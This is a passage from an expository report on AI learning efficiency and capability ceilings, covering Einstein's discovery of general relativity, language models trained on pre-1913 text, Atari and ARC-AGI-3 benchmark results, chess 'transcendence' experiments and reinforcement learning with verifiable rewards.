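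But a webcam reduces the spectrum to three numbers per pixel, one for each colour filter, so it doesn't record the fine lines in the Sun's spectrum. The machine also has no information about which wavelengths each filter lets through. The argument is much stronger for a camera with a spectrograph attached, though that is again an instrument that somebody built for the purpose.

titotal had also set a trap for his readers. He illustrated the post with pictures of an apple and some grass, then revealed that both were computer graphics, made by programs that contain neither Newton's law of gravity nor Einstein's. A machine that inferred general relativity from them would have inferred something that played no part in producing the motion. Defenders answer that the pictures still come from a universe with programmers in it, and that a reasoner could ask which laws of physics allow programmers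 to exist. An ideal reasoner could indeed do this. A real one would have to simulate whole universes to find out, and the computation would defeat it long before it ran out of data.

The most interesting reply concerns simplicity. Einstein's field equations fit on one line:

Rᵢₖ − ½ gᵢₖ R = −κ Tᵢₖ

The left side of Einstein's field equations describes the curvature of space and time, and the right side describes the matter and energy that cause it. Written out in full, the equations are far longer than Newton's law, but a mind that had spent lifetimes on curved geometry might regard flat space as the odd special case. However, titotal objects that anybody programming a falling apple would use neither theory and would just make it accelerate downwards at a constant rate. His critics point out that he has confused how quickly a law can be computed with how briefly it can be stated, and Solomonoff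 induction favours only brevity.

They are right about that, but it doesn't establish the claim about the three frames. A program that predicts a video has to describe the camera, the lighting and the apple as well as the law of gravity, and those descriptions take many more bits than any of the laws. A program with the wrong law could easily be shorter overall if it described the camera in slightly fewer bits. Nobody has calculated which program would be shorter.

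A superintelligence that saw an apple fall might therefore think of the right theory, but it would not have reason to believe it. That possibility gives little idea of what a real system could do. Any real AI would also have far more evidence, as titotal acknowledges, because it could read everything that physicists have measured. The practical question is whether an AI with that knowledge could find the next theory.

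### The evidence Einstein had

Einstein's general relativity is the standard example of a theory developed from little data. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026), a position paper from Google DeepMind, reconstructs the evidence he had. Newton's theory of gravity was extremely accurate. Its one known failure was that Mercury's orbit turned faster than predicted, by about a hundredth of a degree per century, and astronomers blamed an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. Most of the observations that now support general relativity came after Einstein published it.

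This partly supports Yudkowsky, because Einstein found a better theory by thinking, with almost no evidence against the old one. But he had a great deal of other evidence. Experiments had shown that the speed of light doesn't depend on the Earth's motion, and Maxwell's equations summarised decades of measurements of electricity and magnetism. Physicists had also verified to about one part in a billion that objects of different mass fall at the same rate. Three webcam frames of two apples, with the errors assumed above, would verify this only to within about 30%.

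Einstein also needed eight years to get from his idea of 1907 to the final equations. It took him five years to realise that he should describe gravity with the mathematics of curvature, and he turned to his friend Marcel Grossmann for help with it. In 1913 they came very close to the right equations, but rejected them because they wrongly believed that these did not reduce to Newton's law when gravity was weak. Einstein spent two more years on a worse theory. He published the final equations in November 1915, a week after showing that his nearly finished theory explained Mercury's orbit. A faster thinker with the same evidence could have saved most of those eight years, so the episode is better evidence that faster thinking could speed up discovery than that a mind could learn physics from three pictures.

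### Whether a language model could take the same step

Zahavy argues that current language models could not have done what Einstein did. He distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Deduction applies a known rule to a case, as in a proof. Induction finds a rule that fits many cases. Abduction invents an explanation for a surprising fact. Zahavy identifies abduction with the "jump" from experience to axioms that Einstein described in a letter.

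Zahavy thinks that language models are good at induction, because their training consists of finding patterns in text, and that they are rapidly mastering deduction. Neither would have been enough to arrive at general relativity. A system trained to reduce its prediction errors would have found almost none in Newton's theory, so it would have had no signal pushing it towards a new one. Even if it had detected the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, adding a planet would have seemed simpler than rebuilding space and time. Deduction could not have supplied the new axioms, because it has to start from axioms. Zahavy says Einstein found his by imagining physical situations and what they would feel like. To do the same, Zahavy suggests, AI systems will need "world models", internal simulations that behave like the physical world.

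Zahavy does concede that a modern language model, given the physical assumptions Einstein had by 1915, could plausibly derive general relativity, and that it might have caught the mistake that delayed Einstein by two years. He also finds it plausible that an AI could notice the conflict between Maxwell's equations and Newton's idea of absolute time. Conflicts between theories drove Einstein, and an AI that can find them has a reason to look for a new theory even when every prediction is accurate.

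For the remaining step, the choice of new axioms, Zahavy offers an argument but no experiment. His definition of abduction covers ordinary diagnosis as well as great discoveries. Language models often propose explanations for surprising facts, for example when a user asks why a lamp has gone out, so they don't seem to lack the ability entirely. They may well be much worse at inventing explanations unlike any in their training data. Any real reasoner needs a way to find good hypotheses without checking all the others, but nobody has shown that this requires simulated physical sensation.

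The record of AI in physics so far gives Zahavy some support. *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) sorts discoveries into new solutions, new equations and new mathematical frameworks. It lists AI examples of the first two, including accurate weather forecasts and a formula for the concentration of dark matter. For new frameworks, which include general relativity, it has only a question mark.

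Shalyt and colleagues also describe a shift in what researchers build. Early systems such as BACON and Eureqa searched for explicit formulas that fitted the data, while the best-known recent ones, such as AlphaFold for protein structures and GraphCast for weather, predict extremely well without stating a law. The paper attributes this shift to what people choose to reward, not to a limit on AI. The successes come from fields with a great deal of data, so they are weak evidence either way about whether AI can make discoveries where data is scarce.

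Accurate predictions can even hide a system's lack of a theory. In 2025, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on the orbits of planets, and it predicted their positions accurately. When they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its answers did not follow Newton's law. The network had apparently learned shortcuts that worked for orbits. Likewise, a system can predict the next frame of the falling apple perfectly without having learned anything about gravity.

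### Models that have read only old books

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a direct test, which is to train a model on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. A current model would be useless for this because its training data describes the theory thousands of times.

The test is easier than it sounds because by 1911 Einstein had already published special relativity and his idea that acceleration mimics gravity. A model that had read his papers would start with some of the ideas it needed. It would still have to think of curved space and time and find the equations, which includes much of the work that Zahavy expects a machine to manage.

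Several groups have trained language models only on text from before an early cutoff date. Michael Hla trained GPT-1900 on text from before 1900 to see whether it could arrive at relativity or quantum theory when told about the experiments that had puzzled physicists. He reported that it made a few remarks in the right direction, such as that light consists of definite quantities of energy, but he thought it was too small for serious reasoning. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford built Talkie, a larger model, from text published before 1931. Its training text extends well past 1915, so researchers can't use it for the Einstein test, but they could ask it about later discoveries.

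TypewriterLM is the closest match to Hassabis's date. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe training it on 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913, which they went through about two and a half times. Nearly 98% of the text came from scanned books in Harvard's library. The researchers removed library stamps, web addresses and other modern additions, and built the model's vocabulary from the old texts alone.

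Teaching such a model to answer questions can also introduce modern knowledge, because developers normally use example answers from people or modern models. Luo and colleagues allowed only answers made from the words of a historical source, plus a short list of common words like "the" and "this". GPT-1900 learned from answers that modern language models had written without this restriction, so its promising remarks about physics may come partly from those models.

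Luo and colleagues compared the models on school science questions and on knowledge of historical events. The recall figures are for versions trained to answer questions, and an answer counted only if it gave the right year and some correct detail.

| Model | Text up to | Parameters | Easier science questions | Harder science questions | Events before the cutoff recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
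| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% | 5.6% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% | 6.2% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% | 34.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% | not tested |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% | not tested |

The science questions are multiple choice, usually with four options, so guessing would give about 25%. On the harder set, GPT-1900 did no better than guessing and TypewriterLM did only slightly better. Some of the shortfall comes from the modern wording. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a different test, about everyday situations, in the style of the 1800s, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40% and Qwen3-4B's fell from 66% to 54%, which still left TypewriterLM 14 points behind.

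Both models still contained some information from after their cutoffs. Talkie correctly names the American president of 1936, and TypewriterLM had information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's two leaks to journals and other series that the library had catalogued under their first year of publication, so volumes from decades later passed the filter. In their tests, less than 1% of answers about events after a model's cutoff showed any real knowledge of them. This is only partly reassuring, because the models also failed to recall most events from before the cutoff. A single late volume of a physics journal could be enough to invalidate an Einstein test.

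TypewriterLM's training data also lacks much of what Einstein had read. The texts are all in English, while Einstein and many of the people he built on wrote in German. Royal Society papers, the only collection devoted to science, make up about 0.1% of the total. Most of the text dates from 1800 to 1900, before the physics that made the problem urgent.

### How much a failure would show

If one of these models fails to produce general relativity, it shows that this much text and a network of this size are not enough. It doesn't show that Zahavy is right, because a model that has trouble with school science would fail whether or not language models can invent axioms. It also doesn't show that the model is below human level, since almost every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed too.

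A success would be much more informative, provided that the researchers could rule out leaks and hints. Hints are a real risk because a person who knows the answer will tend to mention only the experiments that matter, and picking those out from hundreds of others was part of Einstein's achievement.

The judges would also need to decide in advance what counts as a theory. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows that an automatic check can accept a useless description. Scientists often simplify a complicated system by following only a few quantities, and one standard check is whether those quantities predict their own future values. A description that replaces every state of the system with zero passes, because zero is always followed by zero. It passed for 124 of 129 chaotic systems and failed on the other five only because of a numerical error. A second check tested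 whether the description preserved information about quantities chosen beforehand, and it rejected the all-zero description every time. In a fair Einstein test, the judges would likewise choose beforehand which predictions a proposed theory has to get right, such as the turning of Mercury's orbit, and would give no credit for text that merely sounds like physics.

Partial tests could distinguish between the explanations for a failure. Researchers could give a model all of Einstein's assumptions and ask for the equations, then withhold the assumptions one at a time. If the model could derive the theory but never supplied a missing assumption, that would support Zahavy's view. Failing even with every assumption would show only that the model is too weak. Researchers could also invent a universe with unfamiliar laws and give its measurements to a current model. This requires no old books and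 allows the use of the strongest systems, some of which have already proved new mathematical results. But the invented laws must differ from ours in more than a few constants, or the model can adapt physics it already knows.

The old-text approach is limited by how much writing survives from before 1911, and more computing power won't change that. Researchers could scan more of it and add other languages, but current models learn from trillions of tokens. A model trained on the surviving text would need to learn much more from each page to match their capabilities.

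## How much experience AI systems need compared with people

AlphaGo Zero learned from millions of games, so it doesn't support Yudkowsky's claim that a machine could learn from less evidence than people need. The most direct test is to give people and programs the same unfamiliar task and measure how much experience each uses. Researchers have mostly done this with video games.

### Two hours of Atari

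In 2015 DeepMind's program DQN learned dozens of Atari games from the picture on the screen and the score. It played each game for 200 million frames, which *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) counts as 38.5 days of continuous play. DeepMind compared it with a professional games tester who had practised each game for about two hours. Later programs played even more. In 2020 Agent57 became the first program to beat the tester's scores on all 57 games in the standard set, using up to 100 billion frames, or 52.7 years of play.

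Łukasz Kaiser and colleagues introduced a stricter test in 2019. In Atari 100k, a program may choose only 100,000 actions in each of 26 games. It chooses once every four frames, and the games run at 60 frames a second, so it gets about an hour and 51 minutes of play, close to the tester's practice time. The usual score is

(program's score − random play's score) / (tester's score − random play's score)

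so 0 is no better than pressing buttons at random and 1 matches the tester.

EfficientZero was the first program to beat the tester on average under this limit. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) reported a mean score of 1.904 and a median of 1.160 for EfficientZero (1.943 and 1.090 in the final version). DQN had reached 2.20 and 0.959 on the same games with 500 times as much play. The means overstate typical performance because programs score many times what the tester did in a few games. EfficientZero beat the tester in 14 of the 26 games.

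EfficientZero is a modified version of MuZero. MuZero corrected its predictions about the game mainly with a few numbers per move, such as the reward. EfficientZero also compares its predicted internal description of each frame with the one it computes from the actual frame. Each description contains at least a few hundred numbers, so a single frame gives it much more to learn from. It predicts the total reward over a stretch of play, which is easier than predicting exactly when a reward will arrive. It also searches old recordings of its play again with its current network, so it can learn from the same recording several times.

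Progress on the test has been slower since then. EfficientZero V2, published in 2024, reached a mean of about 2.4 and a median of about 1.3. The test is also easier for programs than it looks, because Kaiser and colleagues picked games that existing programs could already learn. They left out Montezuma's Revenge, in which a player has to climb, jump and fetch a key before scoring. The tester's score after two hours also doesn't show how quickly he reached it, and most people can play a simple Atari game passably within minutes.

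### What people bring to a new game

A person who sees a ladder in a video game expects to climb it. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Rachit Dubey and colleagues measured how much such expectations help players. They built a simple platform game with ladders, spikes and a key, then changed how it looked without changing how it worked. Some versions replaced the objects with plain blocks of colour. Others hid which parts of the screen contained objects, or gave identical things different appearances.

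Players finished the original video game in about two minutes. When researchers changed the game so that players could not use some of their prior knowledge, they took more than 20 minutes. Players did much worse when they could not rely on general expectations, such as that the screen contains distinct objects and that things which look alike behave alike. When the researchers changed only the textures, people took about twice as long as on the original, while a reinforcement learning program took about the same time on both versions because it had no prior expectations about objects such as ladders.

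So a large part of the human advantage in such games comes from earlier learning, though probably not all of it. Even the disguised game left players with a lot of useful knowledge, such as that games have goals and that pressing a key moves something, so a fair comparison has to use games in which earlier knowledge helps both sides as little as possible.

### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit founded by François Chollet and Mike Knoop, designed a benchmark for this purpose. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small games, called environments, each shown on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player has at most five keys and an undo button and can click on a cell, and nothing changes until the player acts. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal.

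The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and the designers tried not to make them resemble existing games. A player needs only what the foundation calls core knowledge: objects, simple geometry, basic physics such as gravity, and the idea that some things pursue goals. The first level of each game is easy and teaches the basic controls, while later levels combine several mechanisms. Anyone can play 25 of the games online. The other 110 are private, harder and deliberately different from the public ones, and the foundation tests commercial models on 55 of them.

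Scores depend on how many actions a player needs to finish each level for the first time, including those spent working out the rules. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the program takes *a*, the program scores

(*h* / *a*)², up to a maximum of 1.15

A program that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. (The paper's text limits the score to 115%, but its printed formula squares that limit, which would allow 132%.) Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, the fifth has five times the weight of the first. A program that matches people on levels 1 to 3, takes twice as many actions on level 4 and never finishes level 5 scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15, or about 47%.

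The score on a single level can therefore exceed the human baseline, but the total can't. A game's score is capped at the weighted share of levels the program finished, so the maximum is 100%. On the forum LessWrong, momom2 objected that the squaring penalizes anything below human level and the cap hides anything above it. Both points are correct, so once a program gets close to 100%, the action counts are more informative than the score.

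The foundation set the baseline by testing 486 members of the public in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two finished it. "Humans solve 100%" means that every game was solved by somebody, and the average person does much worse. In the public games in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, players finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. One game was solved by all ten of its players, and another by only two of 14. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) puts the average tester at about 48% on the public games, well below the 90% that Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, claims people reliably exceed.

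The baseline was originally the second-best player's result on each level. Shortly after the launch, ARC Prize changed it to the median result among players who finished the level and raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%. The best launch score is 0.50% under the new rules.

### From 0.5% to 99.9%

Scores rose very quickly. The table shows results on the private games the foundation uses to test commercial models. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game and determines what information the model keeps between moves.

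| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The December figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report on that year's results.

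The Standard harness treats every company's model the same way. The model sees the game and keeps any notes it writes in its replies, but it loses its private reasoning after each move. OpenAI investigated the effect in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8%, and found that the model had to work out the game again on every turn. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI's researchers kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

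The Provider Adapter harness, which ARC Prize now reports alongside the standard one, makes the same two changes and doesn't tell the model anything about the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and its reasoning setting at "none", compared with 62.7% at maximum reasoning without the adapter.

Scores from the two columns should not be compared with each other. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many outlets, including TNW, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%. For a comparison with people, though, the adapter is fairer, because human players also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. Chollet accepts settings of this kind if every customer can use them and nobody developed them for the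 benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the games. The foundation had seen one such harness, built at Duke University, raise Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game and leave it at 0% on another.

With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. A model that has worked out the rules usually needs about as many actions as a person, whereas ARC Prize had expected programs to need far more exploration than people even when they succeeded. Astra used its own compact notation to record where objects were in each game, what each control did and which moves it planned.

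### How much Astra's result proves

This is the best evidence so far for Yudkowsky's claim about evidence, since it counts experience directly and the machine needed less. But the comparison is with the median successful player, not the best one. The foundation also paid people five dollars for each game they finished and nothing for saving actions, and they had about 20 minutes a game, so it often made sense for them to press a button and see what happened. Astra could think for any length of time between actions, because the benchmark doesn't count thinking. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, while the human testers cost about $13 per attempt before bonuses. Part of Astra's saving in actions therefore came from using more computation, which is worthwhile wherever experience costs more than computation.

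It's also unclear how unfamiliar the games were. Developers have been able to study the format since the 2025 preview, and a company could generate thousands of similar games and train on them. A model trained that way would need few actions in the test, but only because it had already practised so much on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises this possibility for Opus 5, whose maker has not explained the jump. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. These results are consistent with training on similar games but don't prove it. Nothing comparable seems to be public for Astra.

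ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI, and it describes the games as closed worlds with fixed rules and definite goals. An action in these games always has the same effect, so a player never has to repeat it to tell a real effect from chance, whereas a learner in a laboratory or a business would.

### Words heard and tokens read

The comparison is very different for language. By the age of 20, a person has typically heard and read 100 to 200 million words. All-day recordings of American families suggest that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, according to the organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a contest in training language models on a child-sized amount of text. That rate gives 40 to 140 million words over 20 years. Reading for an hour a day from the age of eight, at 240 words a minute, adds about 63 million.

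Most leading companies no longer publish how much text they train on, but Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives a figure of 36 trillion tokens. At three quarters of a word per token, that is about 27 trillion words, or at least 135,000 times as many as a 20-year-old has encountered.

The ratio exaggerates the gap, because Qwen3 also learned to program and to use 119 languages and dialects, which no 20-year-old can do. It would be better to compare how much text each needs to reach the same ability. For grammar, a model may not need much more than a child gets. In the first BabyLM contest, in 2023, the winning models were trained on 100 million words or fewer and did better on the contest's tests than models trained on trillions. For knowledge and reasoning, the gap looks much wider. TypewriterLM, the model of 1913, had trouble with school science tests that teenagers pass, even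 though it was trained on at least 200 times as many words as a 20-year-old has met. Its old sources and small size account for some of that difficulty.

People don't learn from words alone. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, 50 times as much data as the text used to train the largest language models of early 2024. But most of this visual data is repetitive, since a room looks much the same from one second to the next. Children born blind also learn to speak well, so vision can't explain how children learn language from trillions fewer words than these models.

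### Training on less

Until recently, developers had little reason to use less data, because more text was usually available and computing power was scarce. That is changing as they run out of good text. In *Pre-training under Infinite Compute* (2025), Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford asked how much a model could learn from a fixed 200 million tokens with unlimited computing power. That is about 150 million words, close to the number a person encounters by the age of 20.

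Training a model on the same text many times with an ordinary recipe eventually makes it worse, because it starts to memorise the text. Kim and colleagues prevented this by penalising large weights in the network about 30 times as heavily as usual. They then trained several models independently and averaged their predictions, so that errors peculiar to one model partly cancelled out. They estimated, by extrapolating to unlimited model size and number of models, that the combination would match their baseline trained on 5.17 times as much data. A single model an eighth of the group's size could learn from the group and keep 83% of the benefit of averaging.

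NanoGPT Slowrun, a public contest run by the research company Q Labs, pushed the same approach further. In March 2026 its organisers reported that a group of models trained on 100 million tokens did as well as a standard model trained on a billion. These gains of five and ten times are measured against earlier AI systems, not against people. If the gap between AI systems and people is close to the raw ratio of the words they learn from, a tenfold gain closes only a small part of it.

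Some puzzles have been solved with even less data. In the older ARC-AGI-1 benchmark, the solver must work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another from a few examples. Isaac Liao's CompressARC starts with a random network for each puzzle and adjusts it to find the shortest description of that puzzle, using no other data. ARC Prize puts its score at 20–34%. Preferring short descriptions is a rough, computable relative of Solomonoff induction, and it works surprisingly well here, although Liao also built in suitable assumptions about grids. CompressARC still trails people, who average 64% on the harder of the benchmark's two public puzzle sets, according to a 2024 study by Solim LeGris and colleagues.

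### Learning within a session

All the tokens in these counts go into training, which changes the model's network. A trained model can also learn during a single session from the text or pictures it is given, without any change to the network. OpenAI showed this on a large scale in 2020 with GPT-3, which could use an invented word correctly in a sentence after being given its definition.

Google ran a closer comparison with a person in 2024, using Kalamang, a New Guinea language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet. Google's Gemini 1.5 model and a human learner both worked from a grammar book, a word list and about 400 translated sentences, and they translated from English into Kalamang about equally well. Seth Aycock and colleagues later found that models benefited mostly from the example sentences and little from the grammar's explanations. Even so, a few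 hundred sentences were enough for the task, a tiny amount of text compared with the trillions of tokens used in training.

Astra's performance in ARC-AGI-3 is another example of learning within a session. Models need an enormous amount of text in training, but that training gives them general expectations that let them learn a new game from little experience, much as knowing about ladders helps a human player. The company pays for the training once and can then run any number of copies, whereas a person's twenty years of experience can't be copied, so every new expert has to start again.

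A model normally loses what it learns in a session when the session ends, unless somebody saves notes or trains the model further. A session can also hold only a limited amount of information. Nobody has shown that a model can build up ten years of professional experience this way.

### Whether evolution counts

Some researchers argue that such comparisons unfairly favour people because they leave out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that shaped the human brain. A foal, for example, can walk within hours of birth, so it can't have learned most of what walking requires from its own experience. By this reasoning, training a language model corresponds to evolution and childhood together, and only the model's learning within a session corresponds to how an adult learns.

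However, people can inherit only a limited amount of information through their genes. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters, each carrying at most two bits, or about 775 megabytes in total. Much of it has no known function, and much of the rest concerns the body rather than the brain. Qwen3's training text would take up more than 100,000 times as much space. The genome contains nothing about English spelling or Atari. It is large enough to hold a good method of learning and some expectations, such as that objects persist when out of sight, but not anything like the contents of a library.

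If we count evolution as part of human experience, we have to make similar additions for machines. Engineers found today's network designs through years of experiments, and token counts leave out the data from those experiments. The people who wrote the training text also had evolved brains and decades of experience, and a model trained on their writing benefits from both. So evolution helps explain why children learn from so little data, but including it doesn't make machines the more efficient learners. It also doesn't change how many further experiments a finished system will need, since both histories are already in the past.

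### How far the gap has moved

People still need far less language than AI systems to get from birth to general competence. Measured improvements in training since 2025 are five- to tenfold, which is large for the field but small compared with a 100,000-fold gap. The gap in learning a new task after training has closed much faster. In 2015, DQN needed about 460 times as much practice as the human tester, and in 2021 EfficientZero needed roughly as much as the tester, although the tester, unlike either network, had earlier knowledge to draw on. In ARC-AGI-3, where both models and people had earlier knowledge, models went within six months from failing nearly every level to using half as many actions as a typical successful player.

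On present results, AI systems need less experience than ordinary players to learn short games with fixed rules. It is not yet known whether this holds for work in which observations are noisy and a single one may take a month. The advantage would matter most there, but no published test has measured how many experiments a scientist and an AI system each need to reach the same discovery.

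## Whether systems trained on human text can exceed people

AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, so imitation could not limit it to the level of human play. Language models are first trained on trillions of words that people wrote. Some critics of the no-ceiling claim expect this training to keep the models near the human level, however much text or computing power they get.

### The argument for a ceiling

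In pre-training, a model scores better by giving a higher probability to the word a person wrote next. A perfect predictor would therefore write as people do, mistakes included. If 30% of the people who discuss a puzzle get it wrong, the model should give the wrong answer 30% of the time, and a solution better than anything in its data would count as a prediction error. On this argument, pre-training stops improving a model once it writes as people do.

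Yudkowsky replied in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a text can take more skill than writing it. For example, a person can easily multiply two large prime numbers and write down the product, followed by the primes. A model that predicts the primes from the product has to factorise it, and nobody knows a fast way to do that on an ordinary computer when the product has many hundreds of digits. Similarly, scientists can copy their results from an instrument, but a model has to predict how the experiment turned out. A perfect predictor would have to be far more capable than the people whose text it predicts.

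So the training objective keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level. This is weaker evidence about real models, because a network that can't factorise large numbers scores only slightly worse. A model that predicts text better than people also doesn't automatically write better than they do. If it has to continue an essay by a mediocre student, the best prediction is more mediocre work, so something other than prediction has to pick out the better answers.

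### Pooling the judgement of many players

A model could exceed the people it learns from by combining their choices, so that the majority overrides individual mistakes. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this with chess in *Transcendence*. They trained small language models to predict the next move in games drawn from a collection of about a billion on the website Lichess. The models saw only the written moves, not the board, the rules or the players' ratings. For each model, the researchers removed all games by players above a certain rating, then checked whether the model could play above that limit.

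The results depend on a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move with the probability it assigns to a person playing it. Near 0, it always plays the most probable move. At a temperature of 0.001, the model trained on players rated up to 1,000 reached a rating of roughly 1,450 to 1,500, and the one trained on players up to 1,300 reached about 1,500. The model trained on players up to 1,500 did not exceed that rating.

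Suppose three players face a position with one good move. Each finds it 40% of the time and otherwise makes a favourite mistake, which is different for each player. A model that copies all three equally will give the good move a probability of 40% and each mistake 20%. At a sampling temperature of 1 it does no better than the players, but near 0 it almost always finds the good move. If all three had the same favourite mistake, the model would give that mistake a probability of 60% and would almost always play it at a temperature near 0.

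Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model can't beat its best source at a temperature of 1, because its expected score is the average of its sources' scores. Players' choices also varied less in the data with the 1,500 limit than in the other two sets, which they suggest is why the third model failed to improve. Lowering the temperature helped mostly in a few positions. It raised the first model's chance of winning by about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions.

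The effect is real but limited. A rating of 1,500 is the rating Lichess gives newcomers, and it is far below a master's. Zhang and colleagues state that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions human experts could not.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, comes a little closer to discovery. The researchers trained the language model GPT-2 on the writings of simulated experts about a fictional world. When 100 experts each had 20% of the facts right and their errors were independent, the model got more than 80% right. A model can also do better than every source if experts write mostly about what they know, even when the majority shares a misconception. It can sometimes combine facts from different experts. If one writer knows where a woman was born and another knows who governs that town, the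 model may be able to identify who governs her birthplace, which neither writer could.

Pooling of this kind probably contributes to the breadth of current models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that leading models now outperform PhD-level experts on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. But someone already knew the answer to each question, and these models have also had considerable training beyond text prediction.

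### Training against automatic checks

By 2016, AlphaGo, which added self-play to what it had learned from human games, had already done more than combine what people already knew. In its second game against Lee Sedol, it played a shoulder hit, a move made diagonally above an opponent's stone, on the fifth line. Players learn to make that move on the third or fourth line. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Finds A Way* that this and similar cases show that learning driven by rewards can create new knowledge. They quote David Silver of DeepMind as saying that people now accept the move as part of Go knowledge.

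Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards applies the same idea to language models. It works roughly as follows:

1. Developers collect problems with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known solutions or programming tasks with tests.
2. The model writes several attempts at each problem, often 8 or 16.
3. The checker gives each attempt 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not.
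4. A formula compares each attempt with the others at the same problem.
5. Training makes the words of the better attempts more probable and those of the worse attempts less probable.
6. The updated model writes new attempts, and the cycle repeats.

A widely used formula for step 4, from a method called GRPO, is

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of eight attempts are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Rare successes therefore have a larger effect than common ones.

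As in self-play, the learner generates its own experience and needs no examples of performance at the target level. Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2024) make this comparison in *Scaling of Search and Learning*, which describes how to build a system like OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. They cite AlphaGo Zero as the example to follow for combining search with learning, and see a potential for superhuman performance because the training data no longer comes from people.

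Training a language model on a fixed set of problems differs from self-play in Go in two important ways. First, a self-play opponent gets stronger as the learner does, whereas a fixed set of problems eventually becomes too easy. Second, a Go player has at most 361 places to put a stone, while a language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000, and does so thousands of times in one solution. A model that started from random settings would practically never write a correct proof, so developers have to start from one that has already learned from human text.

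### Whether the training adds abilities

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether this starting point becomes a ceiling. They compared models before and after training with verifiable rewards, using a measure called pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

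pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose an untrained model solves each of ten problems 5% of the time. Training raises this to 80% on six of them and reduces it to zero on the other four. With one attempt per problem, the average score rises from 5% to 48%. With 18 attempts, the untrained model has a 60% chance of solving each problem, so its average score matches the trained model's. With 256 attempts, it solves practically all ten, while the trained model still solves only six. Users would prefer the trained model even though it can solve fewer of the problems.

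In practice, researchers take n attempts, count the c that succeed, and calculate the chance that a random selection of k would include a success:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With two successes in ten attempts, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%.

Yue and colleagues found the pattern in this example across mathematics, programming and questions about pictures. The table shows one model with 7 billion parameters on 821 mathematics problems that it had not trained on:

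| Training steps | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

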